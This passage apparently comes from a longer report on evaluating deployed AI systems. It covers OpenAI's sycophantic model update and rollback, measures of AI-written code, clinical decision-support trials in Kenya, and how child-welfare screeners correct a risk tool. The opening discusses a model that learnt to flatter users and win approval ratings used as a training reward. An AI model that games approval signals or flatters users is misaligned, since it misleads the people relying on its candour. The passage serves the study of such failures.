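Approval rises from 78% to 86%, but 400 more people go ahead without a warning. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's actual test had a further weakness because one of its measures, thumbs ratings, had also been used as a reward in training. A model that had learnt to win approval by being less candid would score well in both training and the test.

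The testers' evidence was valuable because it was of a different kind, but it was also vague. A company would release very few models if it held back every one that somebody found slightly odd. A reasonable response would have been to find out what felt wrong, for instance by having the testers give both versions a series of bad plans and count how many of each version's replies raised objections.

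OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction, offer some models to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the failure, so they don't show how well the new process works.

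OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, so that later versions would be checked for a failure found in use. A developer can build such tests by collecting conversations that went wrong, removing personal details and writing down what an acceptable answer must do. For example, if a model praised a user's dangerous plan, later versions might have to mention the danger to pass. The developer also needs to keep some variants out of training, because a model can learn to handle the known prompts and still flatter people in other conversations. Such a test protects against a repeat of a known failure, but nobody had written one for sycophancy by April 2025.

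### Merged code, released code and used code

Outcomes are relatively easy to measure in software because programmers' tools record nearly everything programmers do. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, someone can *revert* (undo) it. Merges and reverts are therefore convenient measures of how good AI-written code is.

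*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase came from company-wide changes. In the study's main estimate, AI tools were associated with a 1.46-fold increase, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

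The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly, but a merge became weaker evidence that a person had reviewed the change. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

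Reverts don't depend on the reviewer, but they happen only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all requests. Without the company's records of reported faults, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, a bug fix was no more likely to follow than a new feature. They read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but these measures wouldn't reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

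Merges may be even weaker evidence in open-source projects, where volunteers often work without a manager or a required reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. A coding-tool developer who counted those merges as successes would mostly be relying on contributors' opinions of their own work.

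Researchers can also follow code further towards its users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with data on their use of AI. It compared developers who adopted the tools with similar developers who had not. The cumulative increase in *commits*, or saved changes to a project, was 40% for tools that complete lines of code, 140% for interactive agents and 180% for agents that work on their own.

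According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On these figures, a developer who made 100 commits and 10 releases without AI would make 280 commits and 13 releases with it. An evaluation based on commits would show a gain six times as large as one based on releases.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains between writing code and shipping it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which is so far below 1 that extra AI output is a poor replacement for the human steps. Review was one such step at the company He and colleagues studied. People there did more reviewing in total, but the company kept up with the extra code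 mostly by moving review to automated tools.

Usage is still a proxy for the value of software. App store data leaves out companies' internal tools, and total usage doesn't rise when a better app takes users from a worse one. But downloads, unlike commits, do at least show that people chose the app themselves.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have studied whether the use of one language model affects patients' health. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and are not doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

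*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and most of the team came from OpenAI and Penda. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians an AI tool that warns them of possible errors. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the warnings they would have received. Independent physicians read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

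Those ratings are closer to an outcome than a thumbs up is, but the physicians saw only the notes. The tool led clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose to 22%, perhaps because clinicians had learnt to write notes that a language model rates highly.

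The study also collected several of the cheaper signals, so it is possible to compare them with the physicians' judgement:

- **Ratings.** Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's responses and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs up. At NIST's workshops, participants had expected mainly unhappy users to answer surveys, but these ratings were overwhelmingly favourable. Yet when the tool's last signal on treatment was green, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits.
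- **Patients' behaviour.** Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that tried to keep patients from going elsewhere might end up prescribing too much.
- **Safety reports.** Staff filed 12 in ten weeks, seven about patients of clinicians with the tool and five about the others. In three of those five, the silent tool had raised red alerts that might have prevented the problem, and one of those patients died. In three of the seven, the tool gave a useful warning that the clinician missed or didn't act on. An infant died in one of these cases, early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't appear reliably.

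The safety reports are far too few to show which group had safer care. But they led Penda to individual cases that an average would have hidden, where a warning existed but had no effect.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and just under 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

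Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) designed a later trial around patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

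The clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The notes did improve again, and the odds that reviewers found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool.

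Better notes and plans may have helped patients too little for the trial to detect. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. This trial had fewer than 4,700 in each. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as death or a hospital stay, would take more than 100,000 patients.

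Some benefits would hardly appear in a 14-day outcome. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who, with the tool checking her work, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. One story can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it leads clinicians to refer healthy children to specialists.

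Agweyu and colleagues also had an expert panel review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The panel judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The 2.2% failure rate therefore measures system performance, and it might have been higher or lower if clinicians had always followed GPT-4o's advice.

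## How do experts correct a deployed system without recording it?

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians only partly followed more than half of the tool's red alerts. A clinician who orders the test it suggests but prescribes a different drug has corrected the tool, but the records may contain only an alert and a prescription. Experts correct deployed systems in several ways, some of which leave much more evidence than others.

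| Form of correction | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|
| Recorded override | The output, the contrary decision and sometimes a reason |
| Edit to a draft | Both versions if the expert edits inside the product, otherwise only the final text |
| Score quietly discounted | The score and the decision, but not whether one influenced the other |
| Changed input | A score that looks like any other |
| Call or conversation with a colleague | At most a decision, often under the colleague's name |
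| Local rule about when to ignore the tool | Nothing in a single case, perhaps a pattern across many |

Only overrides are reliably recorded as corrections. An evaluator who doesn't know about the other kinds of correction may credit the model with their results.

Much of the evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener takes down the allegation, searches the county's records and runs the tool, which uses those records to compute a score from 1 to 20. The first version computed one score for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another for the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. It displayed the higher score. A supervisor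 then decides whether to *screen in* the report, meaning send it for investigation. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the supervisor has to document a reason for screening it out.

### A fault that workers compensated for

For about the first year and a half, some of the tool's scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for some of its inputs, so the scores could leave out parts of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores the tool should have shown. They compared both sets of scores with workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals in which the workers had seen a score and were free to decide either way.

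Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

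Workers compensated less for scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the false labels.

The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. In the 11-to-15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who visit families don't see the score, so they were not following it.

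De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information. They had also learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may have noticed that some scores looked wrong, or judged the family first and given the score little weight. The steady screen-in rate for true mandatory cases fits the second explanation better. If so, workers corrected the fault without knowing about it, and had nothing to report. An evaluator who looked only at the county's decisions would have had little reason to suspect the tool.

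### What the workers knew and the tool did not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), researchers visited the office in July 2021 to watch workers use the tool. The study draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers saw only 21 recommendations or decisions made with the tool, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of correction occur than of how often they occur.

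The workers had information that the county's databases lacked. In one case the tool gave a high score, apparently because its inputs included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other immediate safety concern, so the workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no record of the visit, and the workers sent the report for investigation.

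Experts can override a system only when it makes a recommendation, and many scores don't give a clear one. Researchers observed a screener handling a report alleging that a mother of four was using drugs. The screener considered the score of 11 low, but she recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, an earlier truancy report and untreated dental problems. She didn't need an override because a score of 11 carries no mandatory label. The database would contain an 11 and an investigation, just as it would if the score had persuaded her to investigate.

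Workers elsewhere seem to treat middling scores similarly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

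Some corrections happen before the tool produces its score. One Allegheny worker avoided selecting too many types of allegation if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Others ran the tool with and without a family member to see how the score changed. If a screener leaves out a doubtful allegation and the score falls from 18 to 16, the supervisor can screen out the report without an override, and the log shows the tool and the staff in agreement. This is probably the most misleading form of correction for an evaluator, because the score already reflects the worker's judgement. The tool's designers had worried about such manipulation, and the county told workers little about how the model worked in order to discourage it.

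Staff also correct the system in conversation. The procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each report, but the staff sit close together and overhear one another's calls. A supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. A third person may supply the fact that settles such a case, and the file does not have to mention that person.

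Workers also developed rules of thumb. Several distrusted high scores for families with many earlier reports if the reports seemed to come from parents fighting over custody. One supervisor discounted high scores for teenagers whose only reported problem was missing school. Workers can use such a rule to correct the same error hundreds of times, but a new employee will learn it only if somebody explains it.

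### Corrections that nobody intended

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined the same fieldwork with county data to estimate the overall effect of these habits. It compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child who scored 15 or more. The county then supplied better data, and an *Extended Analysis* of the paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the results.

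| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap under the imaginary policy depends partly on the cut-off, but even a much stricter cut-off would have produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions did. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, it would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions hardly changed when the tool arrived, so they did more to keep the tool from widening the disparity than to reduce the disparity that already existed. A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, since rates of need may differ between groups.

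Most of the workers weren't trying to narrow the racial gap. Some deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, but others said they paid no attention to race. They distrusted scores that seemed to be based on a family's use of public services, and Black families in the county had more contact with those services. One supervisor described the smaller disparity as "not the intention, just the outcome". A form asking workers to record their corrections for racial bias would have missed much of this effect.

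### Nurses between the model and the doctor

At Duke, the rapid response nurses who consult Sepsis Watch phone the doctors in the emergency department. In *Repairing Innovation*, their 2020 report on how the hospital introduced the system, Elish and Watkins call much of what these nurses did "repair work". The new tool disrupted working relationships, and the nurses had to restore them before it could be useful. They had to tell doctors, who ranked above them, that a patient might have sepsis, in a way the doctors would accept.

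The research was ethnographic. An earlier paper on the same project, Elish (2018), drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit. Ethnography can show that nurses intervened between the model and the doctor, but not how many false alerts they stopped.

Doctors sometimes responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told WIRED that when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, she had no good answer because the warning came from an algorithm. The article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, reports that nurses began to review the patient's chart before calling and avoided passing on alerts at certain times of day. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the page for a talk with Sarro, adds that the nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules.

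A nurse who reads the chart can add the evidence that makes a sound alert convincing, or decide that an alert isn't worth a call. If the nurse calls and the doctor orders antibiotics, the hospital's log records the alert and the treatment but not the nurse's check. An evaluator could easily mistake the doctor's response to the nurse for a response to the model. If a hospital sent the same alerts straight to doctors' phones, the doctors might respond much less well, even though the model was equally accurate.

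### Corrections to language models

With a language model, the expert often corrects a draft. Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, gives an example from his own work as a systems engineer. He had reserved some processor cores for time-critical tasks, and an AI assistant recommended a fast Linux mechanism for handling files near those cores. But for some files, the mechanism passes the work to background threads, which the operating system may run on the reserved cores. The recommendation was plausible, and seeing the problem took specialist knowledge.

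He changed the code and also wrote a general rule into a file that the assistant reads at the start of later sessions. If he had only changed the code, the finished program would have contained no sign of the mistake, and the assistant could have repeated it in the next session, because a chat correction normally disappears when the session ends. He says the same kind of error has not recurred in his use, but this is one engineer's account, and he doesn't present it as a test of the method.

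Many programmers keep such files. Andrikopoulos cites an analysis of 401 open-source repositories that contained them. The files preserve some of what experts know as instructions to the assistant, but they don't record how often it was wrong. A rule that works also leaves less evidence over time, because the error it prevents no longer appears.

Corrections go unrecorded in a similar way in larger software projects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the records included reviewers' comments on AI-written code. If a programmer rewrites half of the code before submitting it, the reviewer doesn't see the mistakes the programmer fixed and can't comment on them. Careful checking before submission therefore makes the AI look better to anyone who judges it by the submitted code.

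### Why corrections go unrecorded

Recording a correction takes time and rarely helps with the case at hand. When Allegheny supervisors override a mandatory label, they have to write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this step to make them stop and think, but Kawakami and colleagues found that workers considered it tedious and sometimes accepted a high score to avoid the extra work. The override log then doesn't record the disagreement, and the family goes through an investigation that the worker thought unnecessary.

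Managers can also discourage disagreement. An analytics team in Allegheny held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory labels. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to assign a report they considered low-risk, since nobody wanted to be accused of not using the tool. Fear of liability may also discourage overrides. If a supervisor overrides a high score and the child is later hurt, the written explanation could become evidence against the supervisor. However, the Allegheny workers mainly described pressure from management.

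Often the software has no suitable place for the correction. The Allegheny tool has factored in the type of allegation since 2018, but workers must choose from fixed categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". They can't record that a caller is probably retaliating against a former partner. One screener wanted a way to remove an irrelevant item and see the new score. A nurse who decides not to pass on an alert may have nowhere to record her reason.

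Workers also stop reporting errors if nothing happens when they do. Allegheny's form had a field for comments on the score, but workers seldom received a reply they found useful. Some replies explained why the score was right, and workers described others as dismissive or hostile. One participant said there was "no point" in giving feedback. Workers told the researchers that they now discussed the tool's behaviour less with colleagues and thought they disagreed with it less often than before. A manager who saw only a falling override rate might think the tool had improved.

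### When overrides make decisions worse

Experts also introduce errors into some of a model's correct outputs, and these mistakes can go unrecorded too. The corrections described above therefore don't show that experts are usually right when they depart from a model.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant can go home without paying bail. Cheng and colleagues summarise a study by Alex Albright, who found that decisions by judges using the score had a larger racial disparity than the algorithm's recommendations alone, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny. The disparity was also larger than before judges had the score. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the score more often, which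 widened the gap. Albright's result concerns fairness, and an override that increases disparity isn't necessarily a worse prediction.

*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If the workers had quietly discounted the scores, they would have lost this benefit.

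The Allegheny data don't show whether the workers or the tool made more accurate decisions. The original analysis scored the tool's decisions as correct for 51.0% of children and the workers' for 46.5%. With the county's improved data, the tool's score fell to 48.4% and the workers' rose to 50.4%, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. The measure was also poorly suited to this comparison. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and investigating a family can itself affect both.

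The earlier figures on mandatory labels show how hard it is to interpret an override even when someone records it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mandatory labels are wrong because of the fault. At the rates that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, workers would override 340 labels, 86 of them wrong and 254 correctly calculated. The workers pick out the wrong labels better than chance, but about three quarters of their overrides fall on labels that the fault didn't affect. Many of those may still be good decisions, because a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a particular family. Others may reflect the person deciding. If two screeners depart from the same score in opposite directions, at most one of them is correcting it, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners persistently screened in referrals at higher rates than others in the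 same office.

Workers' rules of thumb can be mistaken too. Allegheny screeners believed that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. A screener who mentally subtracted a few points for a large family would have made the error worse.

The Kenyan trial suggests that experts also reject good advice from language models. Clinicians ignored nearly three times as many red alerts as the expert panel declined to endorse. Even if they ignored every alert the panel declined to endorse, about two thirds of the alerts they ignored would still have been appropriate. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write in the notes, such as a patient who had already refused the treatment. Without a record of those reasons, an evaluator can't tell these clinicians from those who should have followed the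 alerts.

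## Can experts' corrections serve as the correct answers?

Experts leave many of their corrections unrecorded, but organisations do record some overrides and edits, and developers may be tempted to use these as labels. For example, a developer can count a sepsis alert as wrong if a doctor dismisses it, or treat a doctor's rewrite of a sentence in a drafted report as the right version.

There is a good case for using experts' corrections as the correct answers. A bank knows the same day whether its loan officer overrode the model, long before the borrower could default. It also has the officer's decisions on rejected applicants, who never get the chance to default. Experts often know things the model doesn't, like the Allegheny screener who knew that a child's father was in jail.

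Outcomes can also be narrower than the goal. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, while call screeners want to know whether the child is at risk. Many children at risk need help that doesn't involve leaving home. If foster care is the label, a screener who gets help for such a child is counted as having made a mistake.

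### What an override or an acceptance is evidence of

Take again the model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, with users who correct 80 of those errors and spoil 9 correct answers.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users override | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Users accept | 20 | 891 | 911 |

A developer who treats the users' decisions as correct will calculate an error rate of 8.9%, close to the true 10%, but 29 of the labels are wrong. The 20 errors that users accepted are more troublesome than the other nine because they are probably the hardest for users to see. A model retrained on these labels would learn to repeat those errors.

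An override doesn't always mean that the model was wrong. A doctor may agree that a patient has sepsis but withhold antibiotics because the patient is dying and has asked for comfort care only. The log then records an override even though the prediction was correct. Edits are ambiguous too, because some doctors rewrite accurate sentences to suit their own style. A "prediction right, other reason" button would identify some of these cases if busy staff used it.

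Acceptances are harder to interpret. A doctor may accept an output because they agree with it, or because they are in a hurry or at the end of a night shift. In Allegheny, accepting a mandatory label took less work than overriding it, so staff accepted some labels they disagreed with. Timing helps a little, since a doctor who accepts a two-page draft after four seconds hasn't read it. But a four-minute delay doesn't show that the doctor read the draft, because they may have been on the phone.

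### Experts who disagree with one another

Developers often avoid these ambiguities by paying experts to label cases away from the clinic. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines how well this works. The researchers spent 11 months in 2019 at a large US hospital whose radiology department was considering five AI tools, where they observed 31 meetings and interviewed the radiologists in charge. Developers had reported high accuracy for all five tools, but accuracy meant agreement with labels, and for three of the tools the labels were entirely radiologists' opinions.

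| Tool | Developer's labels | Labels in the hospital's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours on MRI | One of four experts drew each outline, and a neuroradiologist revised and approved it | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Flags urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience | Agreed opinion of two senior chest radiologists |
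| Marks likely cancers on mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist, with biopsy or a three-month follow-up for some |

None of the tools met expectations in the hospital's tests. The radiologists found the brain tool's outlines atrocious, but when they displayed their own expert's outline, they found faults in that too and described very different ways of drawing it. Their field had several standards for outlining a tumour, and each gave a different result. Estimates of bone age also vary, even when the same radiologist reads the same X-ray twice. One of the radiologists said, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

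A poor result could therefore mean that the tool was bad, the hospital's labels were bad, or the developer's experts and the hospital's experts followed different standards. The hospital still took the brain, bone-age and chest tools further. One radiologist thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement.

Whether a label is correct can also depend on how the tool will be used. The developer of the chest tool labelled an enlarged heart as abnormal. The hospital changed that label to normal for its test because it wanted to use the tool to decide which X-rays to read first.

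Even modest disagreement between experts makes their labels a less reliable measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose two radiologists each answer 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 82% of cases, and a perfect model will agree with either of them in only 90%. A model that imitated one radiologist's mistakes would score higher against that radiologist's answers than the perfect model would. Disagreement may be larger in practice. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings of the same material commonly differ by 30–40% or more, though they cite no study for that figure.

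Labels made away from the clinic may also leave out what experts know. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a mammogram tool that beat every radiologist in its developers' test. The panel of radiologists saw one mammogram per patient and no earlier images, so that they had the same information as the model. At the hospital, radiologists considered it malpractice to ignore earlier images. The 2023 article says the panel's opinions were the labels, while the 2021 article lists biopsy results as the labels. Perhaps the developers used the biopsies for training and the panel for the comparison with people. Either way, the test showed that the tool could beat radiologists working without much of their usual evidence. Overrides have an advantage here because the doctor can look at earlier images and examine the patient.

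### Labels that the model has influenced

That doctor has usually seen the model's answer as well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. An expert who has seen the model's answer is no longer judging independently of it, and tends to repeat its errors.

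This matters most when the model writes the first draft. Suppose a model drafts 100 reports on chest X-rays, and 10 of the drafts omit a nodule. Radiologists working alone would have found 9 of the 10 nodules, but when they start from a fluent draft, they add only 5. A developer who compares the drafts with the signed reports will count 5 omissions instead of 10. The other 5 signed reports repeat the model's omission, so the developer is partly scoring the model against its own output. Retraining on the signed reports would then treat those omissions as correct.

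The same labels are unfair to competing models. If the hospital tests a second model by how closely its text matches the signed reports, the first model has an advantage because it wrote most of the wording in those reports. A second model that mentions all ten nodules would lose marks for the five that the signed reports leave out.

Doctors can supply independent labels if they record their own finding before they see the model's. This takes extra time, so a hospital might ask for it only in a random sample of cases. In a silent run, doctors don't see the model's findings, so their ordinary decisions are independent without extra work.

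### Using experts' decisions only where they agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and their co-authors propose learning from experts where nearly all of them would decide alike, and from outcomes everywhere else. Their label is

label = expert's decision, if the case is in the consistent group; recorded outcome, if it is not.

Cases on which experts would consistently agree are hard to identify, because in most organisations only one expert decides each case. The first step is to train a model to predict the expert's decision from the record. If the model is well calibrated and gives a certain kind of report a 95% chance of being investigated, then screeners have investigated about 95% of such reports.

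A confident prediction could still reflect one person's habits. If a single screener takes all the weekend calls and always investigates reports from bars, the model will predict those decisions confidently. The method therefore calculates how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. A case stays in the consistent group only if no expert has much influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread across many experts and mostly shifts the prediction in the same direction.

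De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. The goal was to find patients who needed priority, including anyone over 65 or in severe pain. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, which many of these patients didn't need. The figures are AUCs for predicting who needed priority.

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on the combined label |
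|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about younger patients without severe pain who need admission, and are very accurate about everyone else | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| All wrongly turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The first row is encouraging because the experts' decisions improved the model even though they were nearly useless as labels on their own. In the rows on bias, the method mostly filters out a bias that affects 80% of decisions, because that falls short of the 95% threshold, but it treats the bias as expertise when every expert turns away every woman.

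Nobody can tell from the records alone whether experts agree because they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the combined label changes how often the model selects each group. In the failed simulation, the gap between women's and men's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the biased settings where the method still worked. A large change is a reason to investigate, but it may be correct. If a model had overlooked Black patients because it predicted cost instead of need, a better label should change which patients it selects.

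They also applied the method to the Allegheny hotline and report that it significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the foster-care label misses. The method also helps with selective labels. If screeners never investigate a certain kind of report, there are no outcomes to reweight, but the screeners' consistent decisions are some evidence that the risk is low.

In a deployed system, experts may also agree because they have all seen the same score. Giving one expert more weight would not reveal this, since the score influences all of them. An organisation that wants to use the method is safer applying it to decisions made before the model's release or during a silent run, when experts don't see the scores.

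A simpler way to combine the two sources is to use the outcome where there is one and an expert's opinion elsewhere, as the hospital did when it tested the ultrasound tool. But if a radiologist misses a cancer and orders no biopsy, the radiologist's mistake becomes that patient's label. Biopsies mostly correct false alarms. Missed cancers may take a year or more to be discovered, and the hospital followed patients for only three months.

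### Estimating how often each expert is wrong

Analysts can also use every expert's answer and weight it by that expert's error rates. Suppose 20% of a set of scans show cancer. Radiologist A reports cancer on 90% of the scans that show it and 5% of those that don't. For radiologist B, the figures are 60% and 20%. If their errors are independent, then

odds of cancer = initial odds × weight of A's answer × weight of B's answer,

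where the weight is how much more often that radiologist gives that answer when there is cancer than when there isn't. A's "yes" has a weight of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and B's "no" has a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The initial odds are 1 to 4, so the odds become 0.25 × 18 × 0.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.

| Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Yes | No | 69% |
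| No | Yes | 7% |
| No | No | 1% |

A simple vote would tie in the two middle rows. An evaluator can use the probabilities as labels, so a scan in the second row counts as 0.69 of a cancer.

Analysts can estimate radiologists' error rates from their answers alone if three radiologists read the same scans and their errors are independent. There are then seven unknowns, the share of scans with cancer and two error rates for each radiologist, and the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns supply seven independent numbers. With two radiologists, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers, so analysts also need biopsies or some other outcome.

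The 93% probability of cancer is correct only if A and B answered independently, which they may not have done. If B copied A's answer, the two "yes" answers are worth no more than A's alone, and the probability is 82%. If both copied an AI tool's suggestion, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that suggestion.

The same reasoning gives a better way to use overrides and acceptances, which is to weight them as evidence about the correct answers rather than treat them as the answers. In the example of 1,000 cases, 80 of the 89 overrides fell on real errors, so each override should count as about 0.90 of an error. Of the 911 accepted outputs, 20 were wrong, so each acceptance should count as about 0.02 of an error. With unrounded weights, the total is 100, the true number of errors. The weights correct the total without identifying the 20 missed errors, and they depend on a catch rate that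 someone has to measure independently.

### Automated judges

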